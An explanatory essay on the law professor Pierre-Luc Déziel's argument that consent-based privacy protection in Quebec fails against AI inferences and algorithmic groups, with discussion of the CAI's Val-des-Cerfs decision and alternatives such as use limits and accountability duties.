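# Pierre-Luc Déziel's critique of consent-based privacy protection in the age of big data and AI

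## Consent in Quebec privacy law and Déziel's writings on it

Pierre-Luc Déziel, a law professor at Université Laval in Quebec City, argues that people cannot protect their privacy against big data and machine learning (software that finds patterns in large sets of examples) by deciding who may use their information. Privacy law lets them decide this mainly by requiring their consent. But an organisation that holds data on many people can infer new facts about one of them without asking for her consent, often by grouping her with strangers whose data resemble hers.

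### Notice, consent and individual control

Déziel criticises the notice-and-consent model, in which an organisation tells a person what it will do with her information and she agrees or refuses. For example, when a shopper applies for a supermarket loyalty card, she gives her name and email address, and the supermarket tells her on the form that it will record her purchases in order to send her discounts. She can refuse and pay full price, and the supermarket will have no file on her. If she signs up and the supermarket later wants to pass her purchase history to an insurer, it has to ask her first.

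The consent model is based on the theory of individual control, which defines privacy as each person deciding who may have and use information about them. How much other people know matters less. Someone who posts every meal online and someone who pays only in cash can both have their privacy intact, if each chose this. Much of the theory's appeal to legislators is that they do not have to draw up a list of private matters that would suit everybody and can concentrate on making sure people have a real choice.

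Oulaï, Mignault and Kablan (2022) write in *Open Banking et utilisation des données des consommateurs en contexte de Covid* that the consent requirement in Quebec law gives people control of their personal information, and they see in it some ambition to protect consumers. In the abstract of his conference paper *Penser la protection de la vie privée*, Sylvain Auclair (2023) of Université Laval calls individual control the foundation of current privacy legislation but considers it inadequate against predictive analysis, a position close to Déziel's.

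### The rules for businesses

Quebec passed a privacy law for the private sector in 1993, some years before the federal Parliament did. The *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (official text, LégisQuébec) covers personal information, meaning information that relates to a natural person and allows someone to identify that person, directly or indirectly. A name identifies a person directly, while a birth date, a postal code and a job title may identify a person in combination. Removing the names from a file therefore does not take it outside the Act, which uses "de-identified" for information that no longer identifies anyone directly but may still do so indirectly. A statistical finding about shoppers in general is not personal information because it identifies nobody.

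Before a business asks the shopper for information, it must have a serious and legitimate reason to collect it and must determine its purposes. Under the necessity rule in section 5, also called collection limitation, the business "may collect only the information necessary for the purposes determined before collecting it". The section contains no exception for consent, so on its wording, a supermarket that needs an email address to send discounts may not also collect the shopper's marital status, even if she is happy to give it. The rule's weakness is that the business chooses the purposes, and a broad purpose makes a great deal of information necessary.

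Next, the business must tell the shopper, in clear and simple language, why and how it is collecting the information, and that she has the right to see it, correct it and withdraw her consent to its use or communication. If it is collecting for someone else or needs to pass the information on, it must also name those third parties or the categories they belong to. Under section 8.3, a person who supplies her information after receiving this notice consents to its use and communication for the stated purposes, without having to tick a box.

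Using personal information for a new purpose normally requires new consent, which must be express if the information is sensitive, as medical and biometric information is. The exceptions are fairly broad. A business may reuse information without new consent for a purpose with a direct and relevant connection to the original one, for a use that clearly benefits the person, to prevent fraud, to deliver a service the person requested, or for research and statistics with de-identified information. Marketing does not count as a connected purpose, so a supermarket that collected an email address only to send receipts cannot rely on that exception to send advertisements.

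Under section 14, consent must be "clear, free and informed and be given for specific purposes"; otherwise it has no effect. As Oulaï and colleagues point out, Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, kept these criteria from the existing text and added rules on how to word and present a request for consent. Déziel's 2018 articles and the statute now in force therefore share the same basic notion of consent.

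The regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), explains how it interprets the criteria in *Lignes directrices 2023-1* (2023), its guidelines for public and private organisations that must obtain consent to use or communicate personal information. According to an English translation of the guidelines (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2024), clear consent can sometimes be implied, but in other situations it must be explicit, given through a statement or gesture that can mean nothing else.

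Consent is free when the person has a real choice, under no pressure, and can change her mind at any time. Section 9 of the Act therefore forbids a business to turn away a customer who declines to disclose information, unless the business needs the information for the contract, the law authorises the collection, or there is reason to think the customer's request is unlawful. In case of doubt, the information counts as unnecessary. Our shopper can get her loyalty card without giving her birth date, but she has to give her address if she wants a home delivery. Discussing the European Union's data protection regulation, Oulaï and colleagues explain this kind of exception on the ground that asking for consent to process data is not coercion when the contract is impossible without them.

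They compare informed consent to the rule in contract law. A person must know the nature, purposes and consequences of what she is agreeing to before she agrees. Consent must also be given for specific purposes, so a business may not stretch one agreement to cover uses it thinks of later. After the reform, it was less clear how finely a business must divide its purposes. Section 14 requires a request for each purpose, but Oulaï and colleagues thought the wording allowed a single consent to several closely related purposes. The CAI takes the stricter view in its guidelines that each purpose needs a separate request, so that the person can accept one and refuse another. This is a regulator's interpretation, and a court could read the section differently.

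A common complaint about consent is that people don't read privacy notices, and Quebec's authorities have long known this. The CAI recommended simplified privacy policies and pictograms in a 2011 report, and Oulaï and colleagues warn that adding more information to a notice can discourage people from reading it. Shorter notices, plainer language and icons are sensible responses, but they assume that people who understand a notice can protect themselves. Déziel disputes this assumption. If the problem is what an organisation can infer about a shopper from other people's data, she may be no safer after reading the whole notice.

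### Public bodies

Consent plays a smaller role when the other party is a ministry or a municipality. A taxpayer cannot choose a different revenue agency, and a government could not run many of its programmes if it needed everyone's agreement before two departments exchanged a file. Quebec's public bodies come under a separate statute on access to documents and the protection of personal information (LégisQuébec, 1982). It permits them to communicate personal information without consent in many cases, including when applying a Quebec law requires it, when a contractor needs the information to carry out a mandate, and when another public body needs it for its own functions or for a programme it manages.

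The statute puts other safeguards in the place of consent, and they vary with the case. Before one public body sends information to another for that body's functions, a privacy impact assessment (a study of a project's risks to privacy and the ways to reduce them) must reach four conclusions:

- the purpose requires information in identifiable form;
- it would be unreasonable to insist on consent;
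- the public interest in the purpose outweighs the effect on the person's privacy;
- the recipient will use the information in a way that keeps it confidential.

The two bodies must also sign an agreement, which takes effect thirty days after the CAI receives it. The sending body records the communication in a register that the public may consult, with some exceptions.

A critique of consent applies mainly to the relation between businesses and their customers, where the law relies most on agreement. It has much less force against government departments, which often never relied on consent in the first place. Whether assessments and registers cope any better with predictive analysis is a separate question about those safeguards. The division between the sectors is not absolute, since businesses may also communicate information without consent in listed situations, including certain police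 requests and research projects that pass a privacy impact assessment. A separate statute governs health information held by health and social services bodies.

### Déziel's work

Before turning to privacy law, Déziel studied politics and economics at McGill University and political theory and international security at Sciences Po in Paris, according to *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). He completed a doctorate in law at the Université de Montréal in 2015, with a thesis on protecting privacy in the age of biosecurity. According to IID's *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, he has taught information technology law at Université Laval since August 2016. He is an associate professor there and leads research on ethics, confidentiality and social acceptability at IID, the university's Institute Intelligence and Data.

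*Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, describes his aim as identifying, measuring and understanding people's expectations about the use of their personal information, in order to give practical guidance on how to define and exercise the right to privacy in Canada. These expectations can differ from what people have consented to. A shopper may have signed a consent form and still be astonished to learn where her purchase history went. Quebec's private-sector Act already gives expectations a role of their own by treating information as sensitive when its nature or context creates a high level of reasonable expectation of privacy.

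Déziel's projects deal with court data and health data. From 2019 to 2024 he headed a subproject of ACT, a research programme on technology in the justice system. Its plans included testing what data can be extracted from electronic court records and whether AI tools can generate new information about individuals from them, and producing a guide to publishing court records online. In health, the Centre de recherche du CHU de Québec's *Pierre-Luc Déziel* lists him as a co-author of a framework for using AI on medical images at the point of care. People in courts and hospitals often have little practical freedom to keep their information to themselves, which may help explain why he looks beyond individual choice for ways to protect privacy.

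He also gives a political reason for caring about privacy. He told ULaval nouvelles, the university's news service, that the more transparent people become to organisations, the more power those organisations gain over them, and that democracy depends on a fair division of power. On that view, a loss of privacy can harm a society even when every member agreed to the terms.

Six texts matter most for Déziel's critique. CIFAR and ACT list the first five between them. The sixth is listed in the *Lignes directrices sur les critères de validité du consentement (renseignements personnels)* of the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), among the briefs the CAI received on its draft guidelines. Déziel wrote four of the six alone, and the question given here for each of those four paraphrases its title.

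- **2018, alone.** "L'utilisation de renseignements personnels dans le contexte de la justice prédictive", in *Archives de philosophie du droit*. How do actuarial tools that estimate the risk of reoffending use personal information?
- **2018, alone.** "Les limites du droit à la vie privée à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle", in *Les Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle*. Where does the right to privacy reach its limits, considering algorithmic groups, individual control and the cycle through which organisations process information?
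- **2020, alone.** "Est-ce bien nécessaire ?", a chapter in *Développements récents en droit à la vie privée*. How does the necessity rule fare against AI and big data?
- **April 2020, edited with Karim Benyekhlef and Eve Gaumond.** "Repenser la protection des renseignements personnels à la lumière des défis soulevés ...", a working paper from OBVIA, a Quebec research network on the effects of AI and digital technology on society. How should Quebec protect personal information now that organisations use AI?
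- **2022, alone.** "Clarifying the Role of 'Control' in Section 8 Jurisprudence", a chapter in *The Last Frontier*. What part does control play in the case law on section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search and seizure?
- **June 2023, with others, for OBVIA.** A submission to the CAI on its draft consent guidelines. What should count as valid consent?

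The 2022 chapter needs to be read with some care because section 8 restrains the state. Judges ask whether a suspect had control over a phone or a file to decide whether the police needed a warrant, and their conclusions do not automatically apply to a supermarket's handling of a customer's data.

It is hard to tell which proposals in the April 2020 paper are Déziel's own. The CAI had opened a consultation that winter on principles for AI and personal information, and OBVIA asked its members to contribute to a reply. IID's *A White Paper on the Challenges of Privacy* describes the resulting paper as a collection of opinions from researchers in law, computer engineering and health, and names Richard Khoury and Philippe Després as participants alongside Déziel. Justicia's *Rethinking the protection of personal information* (2020) adds that the paper includes detailed comments from the Cyberjustice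 Laboratory at the Université de Montréal. Déziel was one of three editors, so the paper is good evidence of what he was willing to submit to the regulator with his colleagues. But a particular proposal may have come from an engineer or a health researcher, so it is safest to credit it to the paper.

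## Why individual control fails against inferences and algorithmic groups

Of Déziel's six texts, the 2018 article in *Les Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle* deals most directly with the failure of individual control. The argument below is reconstructed from the article's subtitle, the readings Déziel chose for a class on the subject, and the passages quoted or cited in *Revue des décisions marquantes de l'année 2022 en matière de vie privée* (2023), where the privacy lawyers Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino apply his ideas to a Quebec case.

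### The argument, premise by premise

1. By analysing data it already holds, an organisation can create new information about people. These inferences, such as a risk score, are information that nobody handed over.
2. The analysis works by comparison. Software puts people with similar data into an algorithmic group and attributes to each of them what is common in the group.
3. Privacy law arranges its duties along the information-processing cycle, which runs from collection to destruction. A person normally consents at the start, when she hands over her information.
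4. Inferences and groups appear later, during the analysis. At the time of consent even the organisation may not know what they will be.
5. The person therefore cannot foresee them. She cannot refuse them either, because the organisation usually does not come back to ask her.

If these premises hold, a person can control the information she supplies and still have no control over what others learn about her.

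The lawyers Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino cite Déziel for the definition of inferred data as knowledge created by processing primary data, and for the idea that the cycle is a "structural limit" of the right to privacy. They develop his idea by adding the point about what an organisation can know when it collects data. The role of groups comes from Déziel's subtitle.

Déziel observes that the law treats collection, use and disclosure as separate, successive steps, while in AI they happen almost at once and are hard to separate. Suppose a music app records that a listener skipped a song, updates its estimate of her mood and picks an advertisement, all within a second. The app has no time to ask for her consent between steps. Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino also point out that the exact purposes of a machine-learning system usually emerge only after training. By then, the organisation has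 long since collected the data.

Good experimental evidence supports the premise that ordinary data can reveal private facts. Déziel assigned a 2013 paper on the subject, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, for a class he taught in June 2019, according to the class programme, the Laboratoire de cyberjustice's *Pourquoi et comment protéger les données personnelles émergentes* (2019). In the paper, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted the traits of about 58,000 volunteers from their Facebook likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model distinguished the two 88% of the time, although few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay. That figure applies to such pairs; in the general population, where straight men far outnumber gay men, many of the men the model identified as gay would be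 straight.

Auclair and Maclure also argue in *The right to privacy* (2021) that analysts can infer sensitive attributes from information that is usually harmless on its own, often without the person's knowledge. They wrote the report at Déziel's university.

### An illustration: the lender

In an invented example, a lender has 10,000 customers, all of whom have read a clear notice and agreed to let the lender use their records to train a credit-scoring model. Of these customers, 500 (5%) failed to repay. The model picks out a group of 400 people who rent their homes, moved within the past year and use a prepaid phone. In this group, 80 (20%) failed to repay. The members have never met, and the lender was not looking for them.

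Anne now applies for a loan. She refuses to let the lender see her bank statements and credit history, or add her file to the training data. But she has to give her address, housing situation and phone number, because the lender needs them to process the application. These details place her in the group, and the model estimates her risk of default at 20%, four times the average. She has told the lender nothing about how she repays her debts, and the estimate comes from data about 400 strangers, each of whom gave valid consent.

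Suppose one of the 400 withdraws his consent, and the lender deletes his record and retrains the model. If he had repaid his loan, the group's default rate becomes 80 out of 399, or 20.05%. If he had defaulted, it becomes 79 out of 399, or 19.8%. Either way, Anne's score still rounds to 20%. In a group of *n* people with default rate *p*, deleting someone who repaid raises the rate by *p*/(*n* − 1), and deleting someone who defaulted lowers it by (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1), so one withdrawal matters less in a larger group. Even if half the group left at random, the remaining 200 would still have a default rate of about 20%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points instead of 4.

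One person's withdrawal has more effect in a very small group. If the only defaulter in a group of four withdraws, the group's default rate falls from 25% to zero, so people with unusual data have more influence over a model than most.

Anne's refusal keeps her pharmacy bills and donations from the lender, but it doesn't prevent the estimate. It may even hurt her if her bank statements would have shown that she always pays on time. If she also withholds her phone number, the lender can compare her with earlier applicants who withheld theirs.

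### Three failures of consent

Critics of consent often treat three problems as one, though they have different remedies. One is the complaint that people do not read or understand notices. The regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, again recommends short summaries of privacy policies, perhaps in graphic form, and giving people information when they make a choice, in its latest five-year report, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026).

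Another problem is that a consent notice cannot describe a use nobody has thought of yet, however carefully people read it. An organisation could ask again once it knows the new use. In a 2021 article on putting existing personal information to new use, quoted by Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino, Déziel notes that the datasets often cover tens of thousands of people, and that the cost of contacting them all could put an organisation off the project. He offers this to explain why the rules for such projects often take the form of exceptions to consent. It does not show that a second request is impossible, and the cost would be small for a company that already emails its customers every week.

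The remaining problem is that other people's data can reveal facts about you. Auclair (2024) states in *Data protection in the era of predictive analysis* that even if a person has never divulged any personal or intimate data, analysts can now generate such data from the vast quantities available. Taken literally, this is slightly overstated, since a model needs at least some fact about a person to compare her with others. But the fact can be trivial, and someone else may have supplied it. A clearer notice or a second request to the lender's 400 customers would therefore not help Anne.

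Déziel argues that individual control fails because future uses of data are unknown, which he explains through the information-processing cycle, and because inferences about a person can draw on other people's data, as they do with algorithmic groups. His argument would hold even if everyone read notices carefully. The lender example shows the effect of other people's data alone, because the lender used the records for exactly the purpose it had announced. The CAI's 2026 report likewise lists inadequate information, unpredictable inferences and the collective dimension of privacy as separate limits on individual control.

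### Groups that nobody joined

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt analysed groups of this kind, which he calls ad hoc groups, in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017). Analytics platforms link people by characteristics such as age or location and by similar behaviour, and the groups need not match any category that privacy or anti-discrimination law protects. Mittelstadt argues that such a group has its own privacy interest. Its members share an interest in what information others create about the group and what others do based on that information. He wants decision-makers to weigh this interest alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

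Déziel's algorithmic groups are much the same, but they seem to have a different role in his argument. They help explain the limits of a right held by individuals, and nothing Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino cite commits him to giving the group a right. He certainly knew the idea, since the introduction to *Group Privacy*, a volume edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, was also on his 2019 reading list.

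Others in Canada have gone further. Researchers and advisers favour group-based privacy rights and a legal category for inferred data, according to one text from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Another text from the Centre warns that software can discriminate without exposing anyone's personal information, by sorting people into groups that the law does not protect and that even the analysts may not know exist.

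That lack of awareness raises an objection, because a right normally belongs to someone who can claim it, waive it or complain when someone violates it. A trade union can do all three, because its members know they belong and have a procedure for making decisions. The lender's 400 renters have no such procedure and do not know they are a group, and next month's version of the model may split them up. Their interests also conflict, because the 320 who repaid would gain if the lender stopped treating them like the 80 who did not.

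One reply is that infants have rights without knowing it, and guardians exercise those rights for them, so unawareness alone does not rule out a right. But an infant remains the same individual over time and has a welfare that a guardian can look after, while a cluster in a dataset may have neither feature. The objection is stronger against the idea that the group itself could consent or refuse than against Mittelstadt's idea of an interest that others must weigh, because a regulator can weigh an interest that nobody has claimed. Lawmakers could still impose duties on the lender towards each person it scores, whether or not the group has any legal standing.

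### Reoffending tools and the place of control

Déziel's other 2018 article, in *Archives de philosophie du droit*, deals with actuarial tools for assessing the risk of reoffending. Such a tool typically gives an offender points for facts like his age and previous convictions, then compares his total with the records of past offenders. If 30 out of 100 people with the same total committed another offence within five years, the tool assigns him a 30% risk. This figure is a rate for the group and doesn't show whether he himself will reoffend, but an official may still use it to decide whether he stays in prison.

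The connection with algorithmic groups is an inference from the subjects of the two articles. In both settings, an institution judges a person partly by what others have done. Actuarial groups are easier to see because their designers choose the questions in advance and an offender can in principle find out his total score, whereas a machine-learning model may group people by combinations of data that nobody chose. The offender also has less freedom than a borrower, who can at least try another lender.

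Canadian law has dealt with risk assessment tools by requiring accuracy. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the federal prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about offenders. The service had relied on the results of several such tools for an Indigenous prisoner despite long-standing concerns about their validity for Indigenous people. The case is not Déziel's example, but it shows that a law can regulate an inference without giving anyone the power to refuse it.

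The title of Déziel's 2022 chapter, "Clarifying the Role of 'Control' in Section 8 Jurisprudence", suggests that he does not reject control altogether, even though it does so little against inferences. In the case law on searches, control is one factor among several. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a man could reasonably expect privacy in text messages that police had found on the recipient's phone, although he no longer had control over that copy. Someone can therefore lose control of information and keep a right to privacy in it. Clarifying the role of control in this case law means narrowing it, which Déziel would have little reason to do if he thought the concept worthless.

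His other work fits this reading. In his interview with ULaval nouvelles, he welcomed Quebec law's progress in protecting privacy but acknowledged that work remained. He also helped write the 2023 submission to the CAI on what makes consent valid. He most plausibly wants to keep individual control where a person knowingly deals with an organisation, but denies that it can protect her against what the organisation infers on its own. This interpretation rests on a title and his public activities, so it deserves less confidence than the argument about the information-processing cycle.

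### The Val-des-Cerfs decision

In a simple version of the critique, inferences escape privacy law because the person never supplied them. The CAI tested this idea in a 2022 decision on a Quebec school body, the Centre de services scolaire du Val-des-Cerfs. Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino, rather than Déziel himself, apply his argument to the case.

The CAI opened its investigation after a newspaper article about a tool that the school body had developed with an accounting firm to identify pupils at high risk of dropping out. The tool's machine-learning algorithm analysed more than 300 types of raw data, including marks, absences, disciplinary measures, financial aid and frequent changes of address, to produce indicators of that risk. Before giving the firm temporary access to a copy of its database, the school body removed 80 types of data that it considered sensitive, including the names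 and contact details of pupils and parents.

The school body could still identify pupils using other information it had gathered during their schooling, so the CAI treated the data as de-identified and still subject to the law.

The pupils and their parents had not consented to the use of their information to build the tool, and nobody had told them about it. The CAI still accepted the use, because public bodies may reuse personal information without consent for a compatible purpose, and it found that predicting dropout was compatible with the general aim of helping pupils succeed. Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino consider this more flexible than earlier decisions, because the CAI compared the new use with the public body's general objectives and not only with the purposes the body had stated to families.

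The school body argued that in producing the indicators it had merely made better use of data it already had. The CAI disagreed, holding that the tool produced new information, which was personal because it would allow the school body to profile a pupil and could affect decisions about that pupil. Producing the indicators was therefore a new collection, subject to the necessity rule and the duty to inform. The CAI ordered the school body to tell the parents of the pupils whose data it had used about the project and its aim, the new information created about their children, the categories of people who had seen it, and their rights of access and correction. The duty to inform also applies whenever the school body uses the tool to collect information in future.

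The simple version of the critique therefore fails, at least on the CAI's reading of the law. The CAI treated an inference as a new collection of information, which restarted the information-processing cycle at the point where Déziel says it breaks down. But this did not restore individual control. The CAI did not say that the school body should have obtained parents' consent. Parents gained the right to know about the indicators and ask for corrections, but not to stop the school from producing them. The decision supports Déziel's doubts about consent, but it also shows that other parts of the same statute can apply to inferences.

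Du Perron and Labasi Sammartino see a practical problem with the ruling. An organisation has to explain its purposes when it collects information, before it can know what a model will infer. This problem is serious when the organisation gathers data to train a model, but much smaller once the model exists, because a school that already knows what its tool predicts can tell parents before running it on next year's pupils.

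They also criticize the CAI's legal reasoning, which relied on the indicators' possible effect on decisions and did not really examine whether the indicators identified anyone, as the definition of personal information requires. The criticism is fair as a reading of the text, although an indicator that a school attaches to a particular pupil's file would probably meet the definition anyway.

Under the CAI's reasoning, the 20% score that the hypothetical lender gave Anne would be personal information, since the private-sector Act uses the same definition. The lender would have to tell her about the score and show that it was necessary. If it succeeded, it could refuse the loan to anyone who objected to being scored, so Anne would have to accept the score or borrow elsewhere. The general finding that renters with prepaid phones and a recent move default more often would remain outside the Act,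 because it identifies nobody. The lender learned this from other customers and could apply it to the next applicant who resembles them.

The ruling is also a regulator's interpretation, and the Commission d'accès à l'information has since asked legislators to give it a clearer basis in statute. In its 2026 report, the Commission says the statutes are not explicit enough about when inferences count as personal information. It recommends adding inferences made by profiling to the definition of personal information, treating the creation of personal information as a collection, and extending the duty to inform accordingly. It also proposes replacing or supplementing the definition's identification test, where the Val-des-Cerfs reasoning was weakest. For children under 14, it would bring back consent by requiring a parent or guardian to agree before an organisation makes algorithmic inferences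 about the child. Inferences clearly for the child's benefit would be exempt, and a school would probably claim that exemption for a tool for preventing dropout.

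## Alternatives to consent: limits on use, accountability and collective protection

The necessity rule is a safeguard that applies whenever an organisation collects information, whether or not the person consents. In *Le principe de nécessité ou de minimisation des données* (2022), Schallum Pierre, a colleague of Déziel's at IID, puts this rule ahead of consent. He argues that Quebec law sometimes lets an organisation use or communicate information without consent, but never when doing so is unnecessary, and that consent to an unnecessary use may be invalid.

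The rule protects people who never read a notice, so it seems to answer Déziel's critique well, but machine learning creates problems for it as well as for consent.

### The necessity rule and machine learning

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 40,000 former patients and wants to train a model to predict who will be readmitted within thirty days of going home. Each record has 200 fields, from blood pressure to postal code. After training, the hospital learns that 30 of them are enough for a good prediction. It could not have named those 30 beforehand, because it needed the analysis to find them. (Quebec has a separate statute for health information, so the example serves to compare the options and does not describe a Quebec hospital's exact duties.)

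This hospital at least knows what it wants to predict. If it only wanted to search its records for interesting patterns, it would have no purpose by which to judge whether it needed the data.

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) raised both difficulties in *Intelligence artificielle*, the consultation document for the AI consultation it opened in February 2020. The document notes that developers sometimes cannot foresee how they will use personal information, although the law requires them to declare their purposes when they collect it. It also reports a common view that algorithms are more reliable and less biased when trained on plentiful, varied and accurate data, which conflicts with a rule against collecting too much. The CAI asked respondents how to apply collection limitation to AI but offered no answer.

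Déziel took up the same conflict that year in "Est-ce bien nécessaire ?" ("Is it really necessary?"), his chapter on collection limitation, AI and big data. The title doesn't indicate whether he would keep the necessity rule, amend it or replace it, but his account of the information-processing cycle suggests his likely reasoning. Necessity, like consent, is mainly a check at the start of the cycle, and it depends on knowledge that only the later analysis produces. If that is his argument, it shows that the rule is a weak test at the moment of collection, but not that organisations should be free to collect whatever they like.

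Respondents to the consultation disagreed about the necessity rule. According to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021), which summarises the replies, some considered the rule outdated, ill-suited to digital technology, confusing or incomplete. They suggested supplementing or replacing it, for instance by asking whether an inference is reasonable and requiring the organisation to justify how it made the inference. Others thought, and the Commission agreed, that even an organisation with a legitimate AI system should consider whether it needs to infer a particular fact about someone.

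Déziel also sees technical reasons to use only the data a purpose requires. He argues that a small amount of good data, chosen for a clear purpose, can serve AI better than a large amount collected without one, and that unnecessary details such as sex or origin can make some predictions less accurate. This is plausible for a hospital that holds 200 fields of data on each of 40,000 patients. It could train a first model on all the fields for 2,000 patients, find the 30 useful ones, and extract only those for the other 38,000. It would then use 1.54 million pieces of information instead of 8 million, about 81% less. But a small sample can miss rare problems, since a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 would affect only about two of the 2,000 patients. The hospital might also need patients' ethnic origin to check whether the model works equally well for everyone, even if origin adds nothing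 to the prediction.

Déziel's argument is less convincing as a general claim about machine learning. Developers of large language models gather huge amounts of text without a single task in mind, and the results are plainly useful. In its 2026 report, the Commission d'accès à l'information notes that automatically extracting data from the web, often including personal information, helps companies develop the most advanced AI models. Such a company could not use a trial run like the hospital's to learn which personal details it could do without.

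The hospital is also reusing its records, which it collected years ago to treat people. The CAI complains in the same report that organisations think about necessity mainly when they collect information. It recommends that the statutes explicitly require the test for every later operation, and that legislators or regulators specify what is necessary in common situations such as renting a home. Repeating the test would help with the timing problem, because the hospital could drop 170 fields once it knew they were useless. But the hospital would still be judging its own needs, and the rule would not stop it from using the remaining 30 fields in a way that harms patients.

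### What Déziel and his colleagues put to the regulator

Déziel co-edited OBVIA's April 2020 reply to the consultation. According to Justicia's *Rethinking the protection of personal information in light of the challenges*, the reply's contributors wanted to explain the legal and technical issues to as many people as possible and to propose a concerted, interdisciplinary approach to protecting personal information in Quebec.

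The CAI had asked for comments on seventeen principles, including limits on profiling, governance duties, compulsory impact assessments and stronger powers for the regulator. Déziel and his colleagues were therefore responding to a list that already contained most of the alternatives to consent. His participation does not mean that he supported every item. The CAI's summary does not name the respondents, so a comment in it cannot safely be attributed to OBVIA, let alone to Déziel.

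The CAI used the consultation to prepare its brief to the National Assembly on Bill 64, which became Law 25. Several respondents had warned that new consent is sometimes difficult or impossible to obtain, and that relying on consent alone to train AI could be counterproductive. The CAI answered that the law already allowed several uses without consent, that the bill would add more, and that this struck an adequate balance.

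### Rules on use

A rule on use limits what an organisation may do with information, whatever the person agreed to. Legislators write the rule in advance, the organisation must obey it each time it uses the information, and a regulator or court enforces it. A law might let the hospital use its readmission scores to arrange nurse visits but forbid it from sharing them with insurers. The law would protect patients even if they had never imagined that such a score could exist.

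Sylvain Auclair argues for such rules in a 2023 conference abstract, where he supports regulating inferred information according to whether its use is legitimate. As ways to judge legitimacy, he discusses the risks of a use, including risks outside the traditional concerns of privacy law, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Patients tell doctors about their health to receive care, so those norms allow the information to be used for a follow-up visit but not to raise an insurance premium.

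Other uses are harder to judge. If the hospital has too few home-care places, it may want to give them to the patients with the highest scores. This is still care, but a patient with a low score could lose a place because of what happened to other people. Contextual integrity helps identify uses foreign to medicine but gives less guidance on how to share a scarce medical service.

In his 2024 article, Auclair proposes two ways to add a legal framework for uses to the European Union's data protection regulation, to protect society. Because this would supplement the regulation, people could keep their existing rights over their data. Auclair and Maclure want the law to control the production of inferences as well as their use, according to the impact on people, especially when the inferred information is sensitive. A legislator could then forbid the hospital to calculate a patient's risk of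 addiction, whatever it planned to do with the result.

Such rules are hard to write. One of the CAI's seventeen principles would have banned the use of AI for illegitimate purposes or with malicious intent, such as deceiving people or discriminating against them. Many respondents found these terms vague and hard to apply. Some pointed out that a well-meant project can also do harm, and the CAI withdrew the principle. The hospital would easily have complied with it, even with a model that made serious mistakes about some of its patients.

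A ban on a specific practice is easier to apply. The CAI proposed to forbid profiling with certain types of information, including health, ethnic origin and political opinions, except under conditions set by law. Respondents did not want a complete ban on profiling, because medical research, insurance and other fields already use it. In its brief on Bill 64, the CAI recommended banning profiling with sensitive information unless the person explicitly consented or the law authorised it. A company with a persuasive consent form could therefore still profile people with this information.

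Quebec also has rules on use outside privacy law. The province's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, said in its own reply to the consultation that the Quebec Charter of human rights and freedoms already applies to the use of AI systems, but it thought that adapting the law could be very useful against new forms of infringement. The Charter's list of prohibited grounds of discrimination would help a patient whom the hospital treated worse because of her ethnic origin, but would do less for one who fared badly because she lived alone and had changed pharmacies.

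Critics can object that if the law concentrates on use, organisations will collect more. The hospital could keep every record indefinitely and promise to use it properly, but thieves could still steal the records, and a later government could relax the rules after the data had been collected. This is a strong objection to replacing limits on collection with limits on use, but it has little force against having both, which is compatible with Auclair's proposal and close to the CAI's position. The proposal is Auclair's, and although he and Déziel are at the same university and share a diagnosis of the problem, that is not evidence that either took the remedy from the other.

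### Accountability

Accountability means duties that bind an organisation whether or not people have consented. The organisation must meet these duties from the design of a system until it stops using it, and must be able to prove that it has. The CAI proposed in 2020 that every business and public body adopt a governance framework with policies, risk assessments, regular audits, staff training and documents that others can understand. Organisations would also have to report security incidents and build privacy into their systems from the start. The CAI would have access to algorithms' code and could impose penalties large enough to deter violations.

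Under these rules, the hospital would record which fields it used and why, train the staff who handle the scores, and audit the model periodically. If a patient complained three years later, an investigator could find out what had happened without relying on anyone's memory.

Most respondents welcomed these duties, and Bill 64 included amendments similar to several of them. Some wanted the regulator to see the training data as well as the code, since biased data can produce a biased model. The CAI replied that it could already demand that data. Several respondents worried about trade secrets. One solution, which the CAI accepted, is to give the regulator full access and the public a general explanation. This suits the hospital's patients reasonably well, because few of them could use the source code.

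Déziel's collaborative work seems more relevant to accountability than to the other alternatives, since the OBVIA paper responded to a document that set out accountability duties in detail.

Accountability can turn into paperwork. The CAI itself makes this criticism in its 2026 report, which describes most of the statutory safeguards, apart from people's means of control, as procedural. In its view, duties to document, notify and assess do more to legitimize the handling of information than to limit it. They can burden a harmless project and let a risky one proceed because its documentation is complete.

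Supporters of accountability can reply that good records let a regulator discover the harm and stop it, but the regulator needs enough people to read them. Some respondents in 2020 doubted that supervisory bodies would find the staff and money to audit algorithms, given the competition for AI specialists. The CAI's annual budget has since risen from $8.3 million in 2021–2022 to $12.2 million in 2026–2027, and its authorised staff from 73 full-time positions to 92. The CAI says its duties have grown faster. It has an interest in saying so, but 92 people are not many to oversee access to documents and privacy across a province's public and private sectors.

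### Assessing risks before deployment

Accountability duties include the privacy impact assessment, in which an organisation must study a project's risks before starting it. In 2020, the CAI proposed requiring one before anyone deployed an AI system that involved personal information. The organisation would have to trace how the information circulated, describe how it kept the information accurate, and assess the algorithm's effects.

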